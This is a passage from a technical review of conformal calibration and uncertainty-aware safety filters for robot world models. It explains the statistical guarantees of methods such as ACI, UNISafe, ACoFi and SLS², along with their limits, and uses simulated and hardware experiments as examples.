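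LucidWM also raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated robot. Even if the falls were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (95% confidence). In a navigation example, an agent that turned around when its uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

None of these experiments tests a learned cost or a safety budget. LucidWM is cautious about rewards because it gives less weight to imagined rewards with low trust. Doing the same for imagined costs would make a poorly understood hazard look safer, so a safety planner should instead treat low trust as additional risk.

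### Conformal calibration

An uncertainty score has no fixed meaning without a threshold for what counts as too high. Conformal calibration sets that threshold using held-out examples. It works with any score, including the output of an ordinary cost predictor, and doesn't assume the score is a correct probability.

Suppose a team has 99 labelled hazards that it didn't use for training and wants to miss at most 5% of future hazards. The team proceeds as follows:

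1. It runs the predictor on all 99 hazards and records their danger scores.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. It takes the fifth-smallest score as the threshold, and the system raises an alarm whenever a new score is at or above it.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the 99 others, it is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. The system misses it only if its score falls below the threshold, which means that it must be among the five lowest. The probability of this is 5 in 100. In general, with $N$ hazards and an accepted miss rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

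$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon (N+1) \rfloor, \qquad P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{N+1} \le \varepsilon$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, $k$ is at least 1 only if $N+1$ is at least 10,000, so the team needs at least 9,999 labelled hazards. With fewer, it can meet the target only by raising an alarm every time.

A person would take about 370 hours to find 9,999 hazards at the labelling rate in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Safe examples don't count towards the 9,999.

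The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. An unlucky set of 99 hazards can produce a threshold that is too high. If scores are continuous and examples are independent, about one team in 20 would have a true miss rate above 9%.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) applied conformal prediction to robot warning systems, such as one that alerts a driver when another car gets too close. The guarantee limits missed hazards but not false alarms, so the calibrated camera-only filter in the rice task could meet its target and still block most harmless pours.

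### What the guarantee leaves out

A limit on the overall miss rate doesn't limit the miss rate for each kind of hazard. If 5 of every 100 hazards involve a child and the other 95 involve parked cars, a system that detects every car but misses every child still meets a 5% target. This happened on a smaller scale with the movable block in the maze by Mootz and colleagues. A team can calibrate each kind separately, but it must know the kinds in advance and have at least 19 examples of each for a 5% limit, or 9,999 of each for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

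The guarantee also assumes that the new hazard and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A planner breaks this assumption because, among unsafe plans, it tends to select the ones that the predictor misses. A team can instead calibrate on hazards from the planner's own proposals, but the new threshold changes which plans the planner proposes, so the team has to test the complete system again.

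Some methods instead calibrate the rate of false alarms. UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold using recordings of familiar behaviour, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that most transitions in a new run from the same source will stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but gives no minimum detection rate for unfamiliar ones, so even an uncertainty measure that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee.

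### Warnings from a few human stops

Conformal calibration can be useful with far fewer examples if the accepted miss rate isn't too low. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person only has to watch a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stop any run that becomes unsafe. The program stores the state at each stop as an error state, and gives a warning when a new state is within distance $r$ of any error state.

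The method chooses $r$ by comparing the error states with one another. It needs no separate calibration set, which matters when there are few failures. With 25 error states, for example, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without always raising an alarm is 1 in 26, or about 4%.

The guarantee holds for any measure of distance between states. A poor measure leads to a larger warning region and more false alarms, but the limit on missed errors stays the same. Feldman and colleagues used the method on camera images to predict when a quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. They also built a controller that switched to a backup mode when the planned path entered the warning region. The backup mode steered towards past safe states. In 30 real flights across six navigation tasks, this controller was safer than the original.

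The limit on missed errors applies to the policy the person watched. A policy that avoids the warning region will visit different states and may fail in new ways, so the team needs new recordings to make the same claim about it. The warnings also come late if the person stopped the runs late, so Feldman and colleagues suggest labelling a state several steps before the failure instead.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

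Conditions often change after calibration, for instance when a road gets wet. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) responds by adjusting the margin for error while the system runs. At each step $t$, the program predicts that its next error will be at most $q_t$. It chooses $q_t$ from past errors so that a share $\alpha_t$ of them would exceed it. Once it observes the actual error, it updates that share:

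$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the next margin. Each step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, so four such steps offset one miss.

After $T$ steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

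$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

This bound holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, although the margin sometimes has to become infinite. For the values above, it equals $17/T$. For a controller that acts 15 times a second, the bound is uninformative during the first second and takes almost two minutes to fall to one percentage point. It also allows misses to cluster, so all of them could occur as the robot approaches an obstacle.

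*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ACI while an agent is still learning its dynamics model. The method limits how fast the safety margin may shrink at each step, and it subtracts the calibrated error from the predicted margin before checking this constraint. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues present this as a guarantee on the probability of safety at each step. The ACI bound doesn't support a claim that strong, because it limits only the average miss rate over time.

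*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces ACoFi, which adjusts the threshold at which a safety filter switches to its backup policy. ACoFi checks the value function's estimate against a second estimate, calculated from the current margin and the value of the next state. When the first estimate proves too optimistic, ACoFi raises the threshold. It took fewer unsafe actions than filters with fixed thresholds, without switching excessively to the backup policy. However, both estimates come from the same value function, so they can agree and still be wrong.

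### Allowing for errors that the robot has observed

Cao and Bansal propose a filter that compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes. At each step, the model predicts the latent state $\hat{z}_t$, and the encoder infers the actual one, $z_t$, from the new image. The distance between them is the prediction error. ACI turns recent errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$, and the filter looks for the lowest safety value within that distance of the next predicted state:

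$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min\big\{\, V(z) : \|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max}) \,\big\}$$

If this pessimistic value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by at most 1 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest possible value is 0.3, so the robot continues. With a radius of 0.3, the value could be as low as 0.1, so the backup policy would take over.

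The limit $q_{\max}$ keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. Conformal calibration on separate recordings determines its value. The filter starts with a radius of $q_{\max}$ and reduces the radius as it collects evidence that the model is accurate.

The clearest example is a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle. The world model learned from 1,500 drives on an ordinary surface. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function's estimates remained consistent with each other, and the car also crashed. With the filter by Cao and Bansal, the prediction error rose as soon as the car moved farther than expected, and the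 backup policy steered it away from the obstacle.

UNISafe fails here because its disagreement depends only on the latent state and the action, so it can't detect a change in the physics that neither of them reflects. But this case study covers only single drives, so it doesn't show how often crashes would occur with each filter.

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. With only the model's ordinary errors, the filter by Cao and Bansal had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the alternatives. When the researchers created larger errors by changing the length of the model's time step and by delaying its images, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent safety filter.

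UNISafe, however, had the lowest failure rate under these changes. It often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and repeatedly called the backup policy, which left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task does less harm than a failure because the robot can try again. By that standard, UNISafe did better than their own filter in this test, even though it was less useful. Their filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

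In the hardware experiment, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. They then replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A replay counted as a rescue if the original throw had failed but the replay did not.

On familiar throws, all four filters rescued many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, but ACoFi and the original latent filter rescued few. When the images arrived 10 steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the best alternative rescued half as many throws as the new filter. The recorded actions didn't change in response to the filter, so these tests couldn't reproduce the stalling seen in simulation. The new filter took about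 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough to run 15 times a second.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of such steps in a run is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the error rates they chose when calibrating $q_{\max}$. In the hardware experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the other two were 0.25. The theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius in 45% of steps, plus the last term, and even this holds only with a probability of 75%. It is also a statement about prediction errors in the latent space, not about accidents.

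The researchers acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold if the calibration runs contain no interventions by the backup policy. They also describe the filter as reactive, since it becomes more cautious only after it observes an error. This worked for the slippery zone because the car had time to respond, but the filter would act too late to save a porcelain cup if the first prediction error occurs when the cup slips. It also wouldn't detect a hazard that the encoder misses, because the observed latent state would match the predicted one.

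### Robust planning with calibrated error sets

A planner can allow for prediction errors before they happen. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, present SLS², which combines conformal calibration with robust MPC in the latent space. SLS² plans a path together with feedback rules that correct deviations from it. It also calculates a tube around the path, a region that should contain the actual latent states despite prediction errors, and accepts a plan only if the whole tube satisfies the constraints.

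The method first measures how far the model's predictions are from the encoded outcomes of held-out transitions. A separate network estimates which directions in the latent space have larger errors, and conformal calibration sets the overall size of the error region. A learned classifier represents the constraint, with a score $g(z)$ that is lower for safer states. At each step $k$, the planned state $\zeta_k$ must satisfy

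$$g(\zeta_k) + \eta + \tau_k \le 0$$

where $\tau_k$ allows for the width of the tube and $\eta$ allows for errors in the classifier. The researchers calibrate $\eta$ on images that violate the constraint.

The theorem covers a plan of $T$ steps and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, with the error region calibrated to a miss rate of $\delta/T$ per step. It has three assumptions:

1. The size of the prediction error at each step of the actual run is exchangeable with the sizes in the calibration data.
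2. The error region at the state and action that actually occur fits inside the region that the planner assumed.
3. The feedback rules keep the system inside the tubes for every sequence of errors in the assumed regions, when a linear approximation around the planned path describes the dynamics.

Under these assumptions, all latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability of a miss at each of the $T$ steps is at most $\delta/T$, so by a union bound the probability of any miss during the plan is at most $\delta$.

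For a 15-step plan and a failure probability of 5%, this requires at least 299 held-out transitions. These can be ordinary recordings without safety labels, which are much easier to collect than recordings of hazards. But calibrating the classifier requires labelled violations, which Nath and colleagues generated in a simulator.

The theorem's conclusion concerns latent states, so it doesn't prove that the physical system stays safe. The classifier may wrongly accept an unsafe state, and $\delta$ doesn't include the probability of that error. The proof also doesn't separately account for the difference between the learned dynamics and their linear approximation. Exchangeability is again the hardest assumption to justify, because the planner chooses its actions by optimisation. Nath and colleagues collected varied calibration runs and kept the tubes within a region typical of the calibration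 data, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't establish it.

The simulated tests of SLS² used about 35 random start and goal combinations per task. In the cube task, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. In the rope task, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

| Method | Cube: safe | Cube: safe and successful | Rope: safe | Rope: safe and successful |
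|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Constraints without tubes | 31% | 28% | 69% | 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |

The comparison with the planner that has constraints but no tubes is the most informative, because it shows how much the tubes' allowance for prediction errors contributes. On an easier task with a two-jointed arm, SLS² and the latent safety filter were both safe and successful in every trial. Even a perfect record in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8% at the 95% confidence level.

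Robust planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step, too slow for a controller that has to act 15 times a second. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but used their ordinary planner, without the tubes or safety constraints.
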